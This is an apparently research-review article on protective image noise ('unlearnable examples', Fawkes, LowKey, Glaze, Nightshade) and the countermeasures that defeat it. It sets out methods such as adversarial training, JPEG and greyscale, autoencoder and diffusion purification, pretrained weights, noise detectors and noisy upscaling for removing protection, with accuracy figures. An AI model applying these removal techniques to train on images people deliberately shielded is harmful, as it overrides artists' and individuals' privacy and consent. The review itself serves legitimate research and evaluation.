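The network trained on adversarial examples had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the most useful features. This makes sense if the noise consists of real features attached to wrong labels, as Fowl and colleagues had argued, because a new last layer can attach those features to the right labels. The network's features kept improving throughout training, whereas with autoregressive noise they were best in the early epochs and then deteriorated. Error-minimising noise left a ResNet-18 with features hardly better than random ones, although a vision transformer, a different type of network, did better (49.57%, against 37.40% when untrained).

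Sandoval-Segura and colleagues see a privacy problem here, because low test accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing from the protected pictures. But training a new last layer is not a practical way around the protection, since a trainer with 5,000 clean images would do better to ignore the protected ones. In 2022 experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 81.01% accuracy.

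The 2023 paper also repeated the linear test on more kinds of noise. A linear model fitted nearly all of them almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 39.58% on autoregressive noise, compared with 53.88% on clean images. This is partly because the noise's random starting values are as likely to be positive as negative, so every pattern is as likely as its exact negative, and a weighted sum of pixels is almost no help in telling the classes apart. A small convolutional network can still detect the rule that generates the noise. Linear separability is therefore not necessary for protection, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe effective noise better than "linearly separable". Sadasivan and colleagues also report noise that is not linearly separable, but they rely on two-dimensional plots, which can make separable data look mixed.

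When the noise is linearly separable, a trainer may be able to find it and take it out. The projection method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues has three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the protected images. Its weights form a matrix W with 3,072 rows, one for each pixel value, and ten columns, one for each class.
2. Factor W into QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. They span the same ten directions as the columns of W.
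3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes everything along those directions, and train a network on the result.

Ten directions can contain all ten patterns of class-wise noise, and removing those directions returned accuracy to nearly 90%. The method did not help with autoregressive noise or adversarial examples. The linear model learned much the same weights from them as from clean images, so the projection left the noise in place. The projection also removes part of each image, and it removes more when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, where it removes 100 directions, applying it to clean training images lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%.

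### The mutual-information account

Partly because of the autoregressive counterexample, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, propose a different explanation. Let Z be the features that a trained network computes from a clean image, and Z′ the features it computes from the protected version. Their mutual information is

I(Z; Z′) = H(Z) − H(Z | Z′)

where H measures uncertainty. It is zero if knowing one set of features reveals nothing about the other. Zhu and colleagues argue that noise protects data by lowering this quantity, so that what a network learns from protected images carries over less well to clean ones.

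They estimated mutual information for nine protections and for random noise, and compared the reductions with the losses in accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.78. For linear separability, the correlation with accuracy loss was only 0.03 when they measured the noise alone and 0.28 when they measured the noisy images. The comparison slightly favours mutual information, because only the 0.78 includes random noise, which barely protects. For the nine protections alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.70, still far higher than for linear separability.

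Their second argument is that if the noise were merely a linear shortcut, it should easily have misled a linear model. A linear model trained on images with error-minimising noise reached 32.09% on clean images, not far below the 39.13% it reached after clean training, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. Zhu and colleagues reply that a linear model's features are the pixels themselves, which faint noise hardly changes, whereas a deep network amplifies small differences. But they trained with random cropping and flipping and switched both off when measuring separability, so the linear model may have been unable to use the shortcut in cropped and flipped images.

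Zhu and colleagues also used the theory to design a new kind of noise, which makes the features of images in the same class more alike. Assuming that the features of each class are roughly normally distributed, they prove an upper bound on the mutual information that falls as those features become more tightly clustered. The noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 to 9.95%. It reduced the accuracy of a simple three-layer network to 14.16%, compared with 62.02% for autoregressive noise. However, a linear model can classify 99.89% of the new noise correctly, so the shortcut account explains its success as well.

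The two accounts differ more in what they predict about a network's mistakes. If the network relies on a shortcut, giving an image another class's pattern should change the prediction to that class, and removing the pattern should restore accuracy. The filter-swapping and projection experiments support this for some kinds of noise. The mutual information account does not predict this, because mutual information does not depend on which label goes with which pattern. It does predict which protections will be stronger and that deeper networks will lose more accuracy, whereas the shortcut account has no agreed measure of how "easy" a pattern is.

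The mutual-information account fits poorly with results from adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs each image during training to raise the loss. On data with error-minimising noise, adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.57%, close to the 85.10% it gives on clean data. Yet mutual information was still 0.0731 below its clean value, about the same as the drop of 0.0722 after ordinary training, when accuracy had collapsed. Zhu and colleagues point out that random noise also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training, by 0.0524 instead of 0.0375, which narrows the discrepancy without removing it. They also measure the features after the network has trained on the protected data. A network that relies on the noise will compute different features when the noise is missing, so low mutual information could be a consequence of that reliance and not a separate cause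 of the low accuracy.

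## What lets a trainer learn from protected data anyway?

A protected picture still contains everything a person would use to recognise the object. A trainer who knows about the shortcut can disturb the noise during training, remove it beforehand, start from a network that already recognises objects, or add unprotected images. Training methods like these, designed with knowledge of the protection to overcome it, are called adaptive attacks.

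### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, which developers normally use to make networks robust to adversarial examples, the trainer updates the weights on images shifted to raise the loss. The shift is at most a radius ρₐ per pixel value:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over |aᵢ| ≤ ρₐ of L(θ; xᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ)

If the network has begun to rely on a faint pattern, the shift that raises the loss most is one that erases or reverses the pattern. The network then has to use features that a small shift can't remove, such as shapes.

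In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) measured how large the radius has to be. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to 8/255 and tested it on clean images. The last column gives results for their own noise, which they designed to resist adversarial training.

| Radius ρₐ | No noise | Error-minimising | Adversarial examples | NTGA | Robust error-minimising |
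|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% | 30.69% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% | 48.16% |

When the trainer uses adversarial training with a radius of 4/255, the three older kinds of noise lower accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on clean data by about five points and needs extra gradient computations at every step.

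To compute robust error-minimising noise, the protector imitates the trainer's shift and looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after it:

minimise over θ and over δ: Σᵢ max over |aᵢ| ≤ ρₐ of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ + aᵢ, yᵢ)

This can work only if the noise budget is larger than the trainer's radius. Otherwise the trainer's shift could exactly cancel the noise and restore the clean image. The worst-case loss on the protected image would then be at least as high as the loss on the clean one, so the noise would give no protection. A trainer can always widen the radius, though the model loses some accuracy, but a protector can increase the noise only until people notice it.

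Later measurements fit this argument. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a radius of 8/255, equal to the noise budget, and its network reached 86.01% on images with robust noise and 85.17% on clean ones. The architecture also matters. In Fu and colleagues' tests at 4/255, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% on images with robust noise, only two points below its result on clean images.

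Robust noise also took 22 hours to compute for CIFAR-10. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested which part of this computation protects the data. The protector simulates the trainer's shift twice, once when training the surrogate and once when adjusting the noise. With both simulations, the outside trainer reached 46.72% accuracy at a radius of 4/255. Simulating the shift only for the surrogate lowered this to 37.90%, but simulating it only for the noise raised it to 88.28%. The researchers therefore adjusted the noise against random shifts instead, which took 6 hours and reduced the trainer's accuracy to about 30%.

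This stable error-minimising noise still depends on a good guess about the trainer. A trainer using a radius of 4/255 reached 31.92% accuracy when the random shifts went up to 4/255, but 67.52% when they went up to only 1/255. The noise had almost no effect on some architectures. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 57.11% with it and 57.14% without.

### Compression, greyscale and augmentation

Compression removes detail that viewers hardly notice, and most protective noise is detail of this kind. In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed image shortcut squeezing, a set of three operations that take little compute: JPEG compression, conversion to greyscale, and reducing the number of brightness levels. JPEG stores fine detail coarsely, which damages faint high-frequency patterns. Greyscale merges the three colour channels into one, which removes noise made of colour differences. The trainer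 applies these operations once, before training as usual.

Yu and colleagues compared several countermeasures on CIFAR-10 against eight kinds of protection. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images. Its last two rows show purification, which rebuilds the images with a generative model.

| What the trainer does | No protection | Robust error-minimising noise | One-pixel shortcut | Average of eight protections |
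|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.57% | 22.43% | 22.03% | 15.69% |
| Adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 85.17% | 86.01% | 9.48% | 74.68% |
| Greyscale | 92.74% | 62.35% | 19.43% | 38.29% |
| JPEG | 85.47% | 84.40% | 77.33% | 82.64% |
| Strong augmentation | 92.27% | 64.99% | 64.02% | 65.06% |
| Diffusion model | 89.61% | 86.06% | 71.62% | 84.67% |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.29% | 86.38% | 88.95% | 90.01% |

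JPEG compression alone restored accuracy to nearly the level a trainer can get from unprotected JPEG images, even with the noise that Fu and colleagues built to survive adversarial training. Making the noise robust to adversarial training may have weakened it against greyscale conversion, after which accuracy was 62.35% with the robust noise and 19.50% with the original error-minimising noise.

The one-pixel shortcut, by contrast, withstands adversarial training because it changes one pixel by more than a shift of 8/255 can undo. The adversarially trained network reached only 9.48% accuracy, about the level of guessing. Converting the images to greyscale didn't help either, but JPEG compression raised accuracy to 77.33%.

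Augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the network rarely trains on the same picture twice. Most protections still work against ordinary crops and flips, and Huang and colleagues found that their noise also worked against Mixup, which blends pairs of images. The "strong augmentation" in the table is UEraser, a method by Qin and colleagues that combines several alterations and favours those that raise the loss. It resembles adversarial training but uses whole-image changes instead of tiny shifts in pixel values.

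UEraser recovered 65.06% on average, but its success varied widely. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy reached 71.38% when the images were protected with adversarial examples, about the same as on clean images, but only 3.82% when they were protected with error-minimising noise.

By 2022, protectors had a way to counter augmentation. To make the noise work on altered images, Fu and colleagues average the loss over many random crops and flips while computing it. This technique is called expectation over transformation, and stable noise uses it too. But it prepares the noise only for the alterations the protector chose, and UEraser still recovered 64.99% from robust noise.

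### Purification

A variational autoencoder uses one network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and another to rebuild the image from that list. Training balances the quality of the rebuilt image against a limit on how much information the list can hold. Yu and colleagues found that a tight limit removes protective noise more effectively than JPEG compression does at the same image quality.

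They explain this with a simplified model that has two classes and independent, normally distributed features. Let r be half the distance between a feature's two class averages, divided by its spread within each class. A large r means that the feature predicts the class well. The cost of encoding the feature, measured as its divergence from a standard normal distribution, lies between two bounds:

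½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 ≤ cost ≤ ½ ln(1 + r²)

Encoding a weak feature with r = 1 takes at most 0.35, while encoding a shortcut with r = 10 takes at least 1.61. With a limit of 1 per feature, the encoder could keep the weak feature intact but would have to blur the shortcut. A high r leads a classifier to rely on a shortcut, but it also makes the shortcut harder to preserve under compression.

The full method, D-VAE, needs no clean data and works in three steps:

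1. Train an autoencoder on the protected images with a tight limit. Its copies are blurry and leave out most of the noise, so the noise is in the difference between each image and its copy.
2. Train a second decoder to predict this difference with the help of the class label. Noise varies little within a class, so the decoder can learn it. Subtract its prediction from each image.
3. Train a new autoencoder on the results with a looser limit, subtract its noise estimate as well, and use the rebuilt images for training.

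To check that the second decoder had found the noise, Yu and colleagues added its output to clean images and trained a new network on them. For error-minimising noise, this network scored 9.6% on clean test images and 91.3% on the original protected ones, so the extracted pattern itself worked as a protection. The first round of subtraction matters most for conspicuous patterns. Without it, accuracy on the one-pixel shortcut was 51.71% instead of 88.95%.

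Diffusion models can also purify images. They learn to remove random noise step by step, so a trainer can add enough noise to cover the protective pattern and then use the model to remove both. AVATAR, the version in the table, used a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Yu and colleagues consider the method impractical because a trainer who already has so many clean images has less need of the protected ones. A diffusion model trained on other images might reduce this problem.

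Stronger noise helped against some purifiers. When Yu and colleagues raised the synthetic noise made of coloured blocks to four times its usual strength, the diffusion model recovered only 41.70% and the best of the three compression methods 41.41%, but D-VAE still recovered 86.43%.

### Pretrained starting weights

A trainer can also leave the images as they are and change how the network learns from them. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 as it trained on protected CIFAR-10 images. For about three epochs, its accuracy on training images and on clean test images rose together. Then training accuracy rose sharply and test accuracy fell, as the network switched to learning the noise.

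Dang and colleagues found that a network's early layers matter most. They took the first half of a network trained on clean images, froze its weights, and trained a fresh second half on protected images. This network did better on clean images than one with a frozen second half and a fresh first half. In their countermeasure, the trainer monitors how tightly the network's internal features cluster by class, since unusually tight clusters suggest that the network is learning a shortcut. When such clusters appear, the trainer goes back to the last good weights and lowers the learning rate, beginning with the earliest layers. The researchers report that this overcame every protection they tested.

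Most trainers can get good early layers more easily by downloading a pretrained network. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), Wang, Ni and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on protected CIFAR-10 images, either from scratch or from pretrained weights with some of the four blocks frozen. With the first two blocks frozen, accuracy rose from 18.47% to 64.93% for error-minimising noise and from 13.91% to 79.27% for autoregressive noise. With the last two blocks frozen instead, accuracy for autoregressive noise was 12.41%.

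Wang and colleagues attribute this to a kind of filtering by the pretrained early layers. These layers respond mainly to coarse structure, which holds most of the energy in natural images, while protective noise has relatively more energy in finer detail. In the first two blocks of the frozen network, the features of clean and protected images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction, so the noise hardly reached the layers that were still being trained.

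The protector can compute noise on the pretrained weights that the trainer will start from, but has to guess which ones those are. In the best case, with matching weights, such noise held accuracy to about 28% even when the early layers were frozen. With other pretrained weights, accuracy was 45% or higher. Wang and colleagues propose noise whose texture statistics match those of natural images in the early layers, and report that it protects better than earlier methods in these settings.

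Pretraining helps the trainer even when no weights are frozen. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The last row shows BAIT, their proposed remedy.

| Noise on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 from random weights | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 84.10% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
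| Synthetic class noise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Robust noise protected data less well here than the plain version, although it worked better against adversarial training. With a pretrained ResNet-50, the trainer reached 71.42% accuracy despite game-theoretic noise, which otherwise seems to work. As the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on protected data gradually fell, which supports their view that the pretrained features let the trainer learn.

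The size of the effect depends on the training set-up. For a pretrained ResNet-50 and error-minimising noise, Li and colleagues measured 57.54% accuracy, while Hapuarachchi and Xiong had measured 30.76%. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, which may preserve more of the pretrained features. The low rate may also explain why their network reached only 84.10% on clean data, ten points below what a ResNet-18 trained from scratch can reach.

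Computing the older noise on a pretrained surrogate was not enough to fix the problem. Error-minimising noise then held the trainer to 59.84%, a gain of two points for the protector. BAIT changes the objective as well. Write xᵢ for a picture from class i, δᵢ for the noise pattern of that class and δⱼ for the pattern of another class j:

minimise over δ: L(θ\*; xᵢ + δⱼ, label j)

where θ\* minimises over θ: L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, label i)

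The inner problem is ordinary training on protected images. In the outer problem, the protector might put the noise for "ship" on a picture of a dog and adjust the noise until the surrogate classifies the picture as "ship". The noise must therefore override the features that a pretrained network recognises in the picture, whereas error-minimising noise only has to be consistent with them. The protector unrolls one training step to estimate how the surrogate will respond. During training, the target moves from wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one to classes that it rates least likely. This progression lowered the outside trainer's accuracy from 23.68% to 14.40%.

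BAIT also withstood several other countermeasures. Accuracy was 21.08% with Mixup and 27.48% with JPEG compression at a quality setting of 20. At a setting of 10, it rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues note that such heavy compression visibly degrades the images, but a trainer who wants an accurate classifier may not care about that. They did not test purification. Each class in BAIT shares one noise pattern, the kind of regularity that D-VAE and the projection method target.

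### When only part of the data is protected

Nearly all the figures so far come from experiments with noise on every training image. In practice, a trainer may collect protected images from one source and clean ones from another. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the protected images hardly change its weights, but the loss on the clean ones stays high until it also learns to recognise the objects.

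Fu and colleagues measured this dilution with adversarial training at a radius of 2/255. When all of CIFAR-10 had robust noise, accuracy was 30.69%. When 80% had it, accuracy was 82.98%, almost the same as the 83.37% from training on the clean 20% alone. As in the earlier mixing tests with ordinary training, adding the protected images to the clean ones barely changed accuracy.

The trainer also benefits from the protected images when the protection is weaker or the trainer's response is stronger. In the same test with ordinary error-minimising noise, adding the protected 80% raised accuracy from 83.37% to 91.14%. At a radius of 4/255, adding images protected with robust noise also raised accuracy, from 79.41% to 88.09%.

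BAIT shows the same sudden change. A pretrained network scored 14.40% when every image had the protective noise and 71.88% when one in ten was clean. Training on that clean tenth alone gave 67.57%, so the protected images helped a little.

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, trace the difficulty to the optimisation problem itself. The protector wants a high loss on clean images, but the trainer's data now includes clean images, and training lowers the loss on exactly those. The two levels of the problem pull in opposite directions. Their Parameter Matching Attack replaces the outer goal with a set of target weights:

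1. Give the images that need protection random wrong labels, mix them with some clean data, and train a deliberately bad "destination" model on the mixture.
2. Train a second model on the same clean data together with the protected images, which keep their correct labels.
3. During training, adjust the noise so that the second model's weights move closer to those of the destination model.

Yu and Sakuma report that this was the only method they compared that lowered accuracy by more than 30% when part of the data was clean. They assume that the protector has clean data similar to the trainer's and that the trainer starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption about starting weights may matter a lot, since noise fitted to one set of weights transferred poorly to others.

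### Other tasks

A protector computes noise for a particular task, usually classification, but cannot control what the trainer uses the pictures for. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested this in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* using Taskonomy, a dataset that provides several kinds of labels for the same indoor scenes. They trained networks on four tasks together: classifying the scene, finding key points, estimating depth, and segmentation, which divides the image into regions. Error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and one-pixel shortcuts had about as little effect as random noise. Even scene classification did not fail when the network learned it alongside the other tasks.

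One explanation is that a pattern can reveal the class of an image without revealing the boundaries between its regions. To segment the image, the network has to learn real features, which it can also use for classification. Ye and colleagues also computed error-minimising noise on the combined loss of several tasks, without success. They argue that the tasks change the same weights in different ways, so noise that stops learning for one task does not stop it for the others.

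Classification noise can still damage a network trained only for segmentation, though less reliably than noise made for that purpose. Li and colleagues added BAIT noise, which they had computed for classification, to the images of Pascal VOC, a segmentation benchmark. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect, fell from 80.9% to 40.0% for aeroplanes and from 84.4% to 60.4% for birds, but rose from 35.6% to 49.0% for bicycles. UnSeg, a protection designed for segmentation, reduced the overlap for all three.

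Ye and colleagues also question whether test accuracy is a good measure of unlearnability. They propose counting the parameters for which a small change noticeably alters the training loss, then dividing by the count for clean data. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.187 for error-minimising noise and 1.639 for adversarial examples, which agrees with the earlier finding that networks learn useful features from adversarial examples. But the ratio doesn't always track the practical outcome. On the ImageNet subset, the synthetic class noise had a ratio of 1.796 even though it reduced accuracy to 4.40%.

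### Testing against trainers who respond

Testing protective noise only with ordinary training can lead a protector to release the wrong version, as an experiment by Fu and colleagues shows. They computed robust noise with and without averaging over random crops and flips. Under ordinary training, the version without averaging protected the data better, holding accuracy to 18.55% compared with 27.09%. Under adversarial training at 4/255, it gave no protection, and the network reached 89.41% accuracy, compared with 48.16% for the averaged version.

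A more informative test would try many countermeasures and report the highest accuracy any of them reaches. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the reported accuracy would then be 86.38% instead of 22.43% for robust error-minimising noise, and 88.95% instead of 22.03% for the one-pixel shortcut. These figures are still lower limits on what a trainer could achieve.

Trainers also can't be sure which countermeasure worked if they test only on protected images. A small set of clean labelled images would solve this, and some countermeasures make the choice less important. Yu and colleagues used the same D-VAE settings for all eight protections on CIFAR-10. When applied to unprotected images, the procedure lowered accuracy only from 94.57% to 93.29%, so a trainer could use it on everything they collect without first finding out which images are protected.

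## Does protection last once the data is public?

A trainer can apply new countermeasures to pictures collected years earlier, but a protector cannot update the noise in copies that others have already downloaded. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that altering photographs therefore can't protect people from face recognition. They tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools made for the public. Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses in Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for artists.

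### Who moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues extend the one-round game between protector and trainer to many rounds, because people keep posting pictures and companies keep collecting them. Each round has four moves:

1. People alter their new pictures with the best tool they have and post them.
2. The trainer copies the pictures and adds them to those from earlier rounds.
3. The trainer chooses a training method and decides which of the collected pictures to use.
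4. Someone gives the model an unaltered picture, perhaps from a security camera. The protection has worked if the model fails to recognise the person.

If a company finds a method in 2026 that defeats every tool released before 2024, it can train on pictures that people posted before 2024 and ignore all the later ones, however good the newer noise is. The old pictures are still useful because faces change slowly, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. A better tool therefore can't restore privacy that an older tool failed to protect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, since the noise has to work against all future models from the day someone posts the picture.

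The trainer can try each new model on the old pictures without knowing anything about the noise. A trainer who doesn't want to wait can study the protection tool, which has to be public if ordinary people are to use it. Users can't study the trainer's model, so they never find out whether their protection worked. A tool could in principle give each user different secret noise, so that samples from one user wouldn't help a trainer defeat another user's protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the design of such a tool an open problem, and the tool would still not stop a trainer who waits.

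Evasion reverses the order. A person alters the input to a finished model, for example by wearing patterned glasses in front of a camera. The company commits to a model first, and the person can then try different glasses until one pair works. Most successful adversarial examples come from this situation, so their success is no reason to expect noise in published photographs to keep protecting them.

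### Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey followed in January 2021. Both add noise to a picture to change the features that known face-recognition networks compute from it, in the hope that it will also change the features that unknown networks compute.

In the main tests, the trainer used a pretrained network to compute features for every collected picture, then identified a new photograph by finding the collected picture with the most similar features. The noise could therefore work without damaging the network's weights, by moving the features of a person's collected pictures so far that clean photographs of that person matched someone else's pictures.

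The researchers used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person protected all of their collected pictures with the tool at its strongest setting, and the results are averages over 20 people. The 5–8% range in the table comes from *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the study.

| Network the trainer uses | Noise on the person's collected pictures | Errors on clean photographs of the person |
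|---|---|---|
| WebFace | None | 8% |
| WebFace | Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 or LowKey | 55–77% |
| WebFace, retrained on samples of the noise | Fawkes 0.3, Fawkes 1.0 or LowKey | 5–8% |
| Celeb1M | Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | Fawkes 0.3 on half, Fawkes 1.0 on half | 6% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on faces | LowKey | 16% |

To retrain WebFace, the researchers ran the tools on pictures of up to 265 of the celebrities and taught the network to give the original and altered versions the same name. It then recognised other people just as well whether or not they had used the tools. This retraining is easier than adversarial training because the noise in a published picture stays the same while the network learns.

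A company can also use samples of the noise to train a detector for protected pictures. One detector, trained on pictures of 25 people, separated protected from unprotected pictures of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard a person's protected pictures and keep any unprotected ones. A single unprotected picture was enough to defeat the tools, and many people had such pictures online before the tools existed.

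The results for trainers who only switch networks are more mixed. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised errors only on WebFace, the network it was built against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, was built against Celeb1M and also worked on several other networks, but failed on MagFace and on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. LowKey worked on MagFace as well. On a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces, LowKey raised the error rate only from about 8% to 16%.

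These results are weaker evidence about waiting than they first appear. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so neither was newer than the tools it defeated. (Both were newer than Fawkes 0.3, but that version had already failed on older networks.)

A separate experiment with ordinary photographs tests the effect of time more directly. The researchers added adversarial noise to the images to fool four networks available in 2015. The share of images for which these networks ranked the right label among their top five guesses fell from 93% to 0%. On the same altered images, a network from December 2015 scored 36% and a vision transformer from October 2020 scored 86%, compared with 97% on the originals. None of these networks trained on the altered images, but Fawkes and LowKey rely on the same kind of transfer from known networks to unknown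 ones.

Updating the tool did not help people who had used the old version. Fawkes 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on clean photographs when the trainer used the Celeb1M network, but the rate was only 6% if half of a person's pictures still had the older version's noise.

A company might hesitate to adopt a network that resists the noise if it is slightly less accurate on clean photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running the most accurate network first and using the resistant one only when the first found no close match. Fewer than 2% of clean photographs went through both networks, and the combined system was at least as accurate as the best single network.

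The experiments leave out some practical difficulties. The celebrities' pictures were already cropped and aligned, and only one person used a tool at a time. On the other hand, the researchers counted recognition as a failure whenever the first guess was wrong, while a police force might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Anyone with a few of an artist's pictures can fine-tune an image generator to imitate the artist's style. In March 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze, which adds noise to pictures to prevent this. The noise changes the output of the encoder, the part of the generator that compresses a picture for the rest of the system to use. A charcoal portrait still looks like one to a person, but its encoded version resembles that of a picture in another style, such as an abstract painting. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures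 should learn the wrong style.

Nightshade, by the same group, targets companies that train image generators on pictures from the web. Its noise makes a generator connect a word with the wrong kind of image. According to Scientific American, a few hundred altered pictures are enough to teach a generator that a cat is a dog. Shawn Shan, one of Nightshade's makers, told The Markup (2023) that it cannot affect pictures that companies have already collected and used.

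Glaze's makers reported that it prevented imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and 85% of the time against countermeasures, according to VentureBeat. After other researchers published IMPRESS, a method for removing the noise Glaze adds, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the method had several limitations, including little effect for artists who were not already well represented in the generator's original training data.

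In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. Paid raters compared each image with one from a generator fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected pictures. They judged which looked better and, in a separate study, which was closer to the artist's style. Raters would prefer the image based on protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it were very strong.

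For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers didn't try to remove the noise. The makers' own evaluation implies that it should have been at most 10%. Their raters judged that imitation succeeded for 6% of protected cases and failed for 4% of unprotected ones, and an image based on protected pictures could win a comparison only in one of those cases. Hönig and colleagues think the difference comes from small changes in the fine-tuning software and settings, which artists cannot control.

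The most effective single countermeasure was a form of purification called noisy upscaling. The forger adds random noise to the protected pictures, then restores them with a ready-made model for enlarging images. With this method, the median success rate across artists was above 40% for all three tools. Contemporary artists were no safer (43.5%) than historical ones (42.2%), so the objection to IMPRESS did not apply to noisy upscaling. When the researchers picked the best of four countermeasures for each image, the results were better than imitations made from unprotected pictures, though this compared the best of four attempts with a single attempt.

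The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues contacted were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed differences that the raters missed, but ordinary viewers are potential customers too, so an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies them. Protection also varied between artists, and it tended to look strongest where the generator imitated the style badly even from unprotected pictures. Artists could not check how well they were protected.

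The Glaze Project repeated the attack and agreed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The project objected that noisy upscaling also replaces much of the original picture, which removes details of the style, especially in faces and textured art, but it later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images than its own reconstruction of the method. It also released version 2.1 to resist the attack, but the update could help protect only pictures that artists had not yet published, or new copies of old ones.

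In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the tools to learn what the noise looks like, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with Fawkes. They trained a model on pictures they had protected with the tools, so that it could recognise and reconstruct the noise, which they then removed. The model detected 99.98% of pictures with Nightshade noise and wrongly flagged no unaltered ones. A single model could recognise the noise of several tools. Glaze's makers had kept its code private to make such attacks harder, but a trainer can learn from the tool's output without the code.

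If a trainer only detects protected pictures and discards them, the artist may still get what they wanted, since the pictures stay out of the training set. The protection fails when the trainer can remove it and train on the pictures. Removing it is getting easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that general image-editing models can do it. According to the paper, the threat may grow as those models improve.

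### Is a temporary obstacle worth having?

The makers of these tools do not promise permanent protection. The Glaze Project cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on its website and describes Glaze as a way to protect artists until laws and regulations catch up. In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the project compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison is only partly right, because an antivirus update protects everything on the computer from then on, including old files, while an update to Glaze does not change the copies a forger has already saved.

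Delaying misuse can still help, depending on what the person would have done without the tool. Suppose posting some pictures is worth 3 units to someone, each year in which others can misuse them does 1 unit of harm, and the pictures remain useful to others for 10 years. If the protection lasts 2 years, posting protected pictures comes to 3 − 8 = −5, posting them unprotected comes to 3 − 10 = −7, and posting nothing comes to 0. The tool therefore helps someone who would have posted anyway but harms someone who posts only because they believe the protection is permanent.

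Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry mainly about people in the second situation, and Hönig and colleagues have the same worry about artists. The Glaze Project has the first situation in mind, since many artists have to show their work online to earn a living. Neither side gives figures for how many users are in each group. Clear warnings reduce the harm without removing the benefit, so a temporary tool is much easier to justify when its users know that it is temporary.

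Protection also has to work for some time to count as temporary. The tools may never have delayed a capable forger, because Hönig and colleagues built their most successful attacks from techniques that already existed when the tools came out. They probably did delay careless forgers, since raters preferred the images based on glazed pictures only 30% of the time when nobody tried to remove the noise. That partial benefit would shrink as removal tools became easier to use.

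Nightshade's makers instead aim to make using unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies prefer to pay for licences. MediaNama (2024) reported that they too expect companies to find ways around the tool eventually. Breakable protection is enough for this purpose, provided the cost of breaking it grows with the number of pictures. A detector like LightShed weakens the plan because a company pays to develop it once and can then run it on its whole collection. 80 Level observes that AI developers have little interest in confirming or denying that the tools work, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the tools cost companies in practice.

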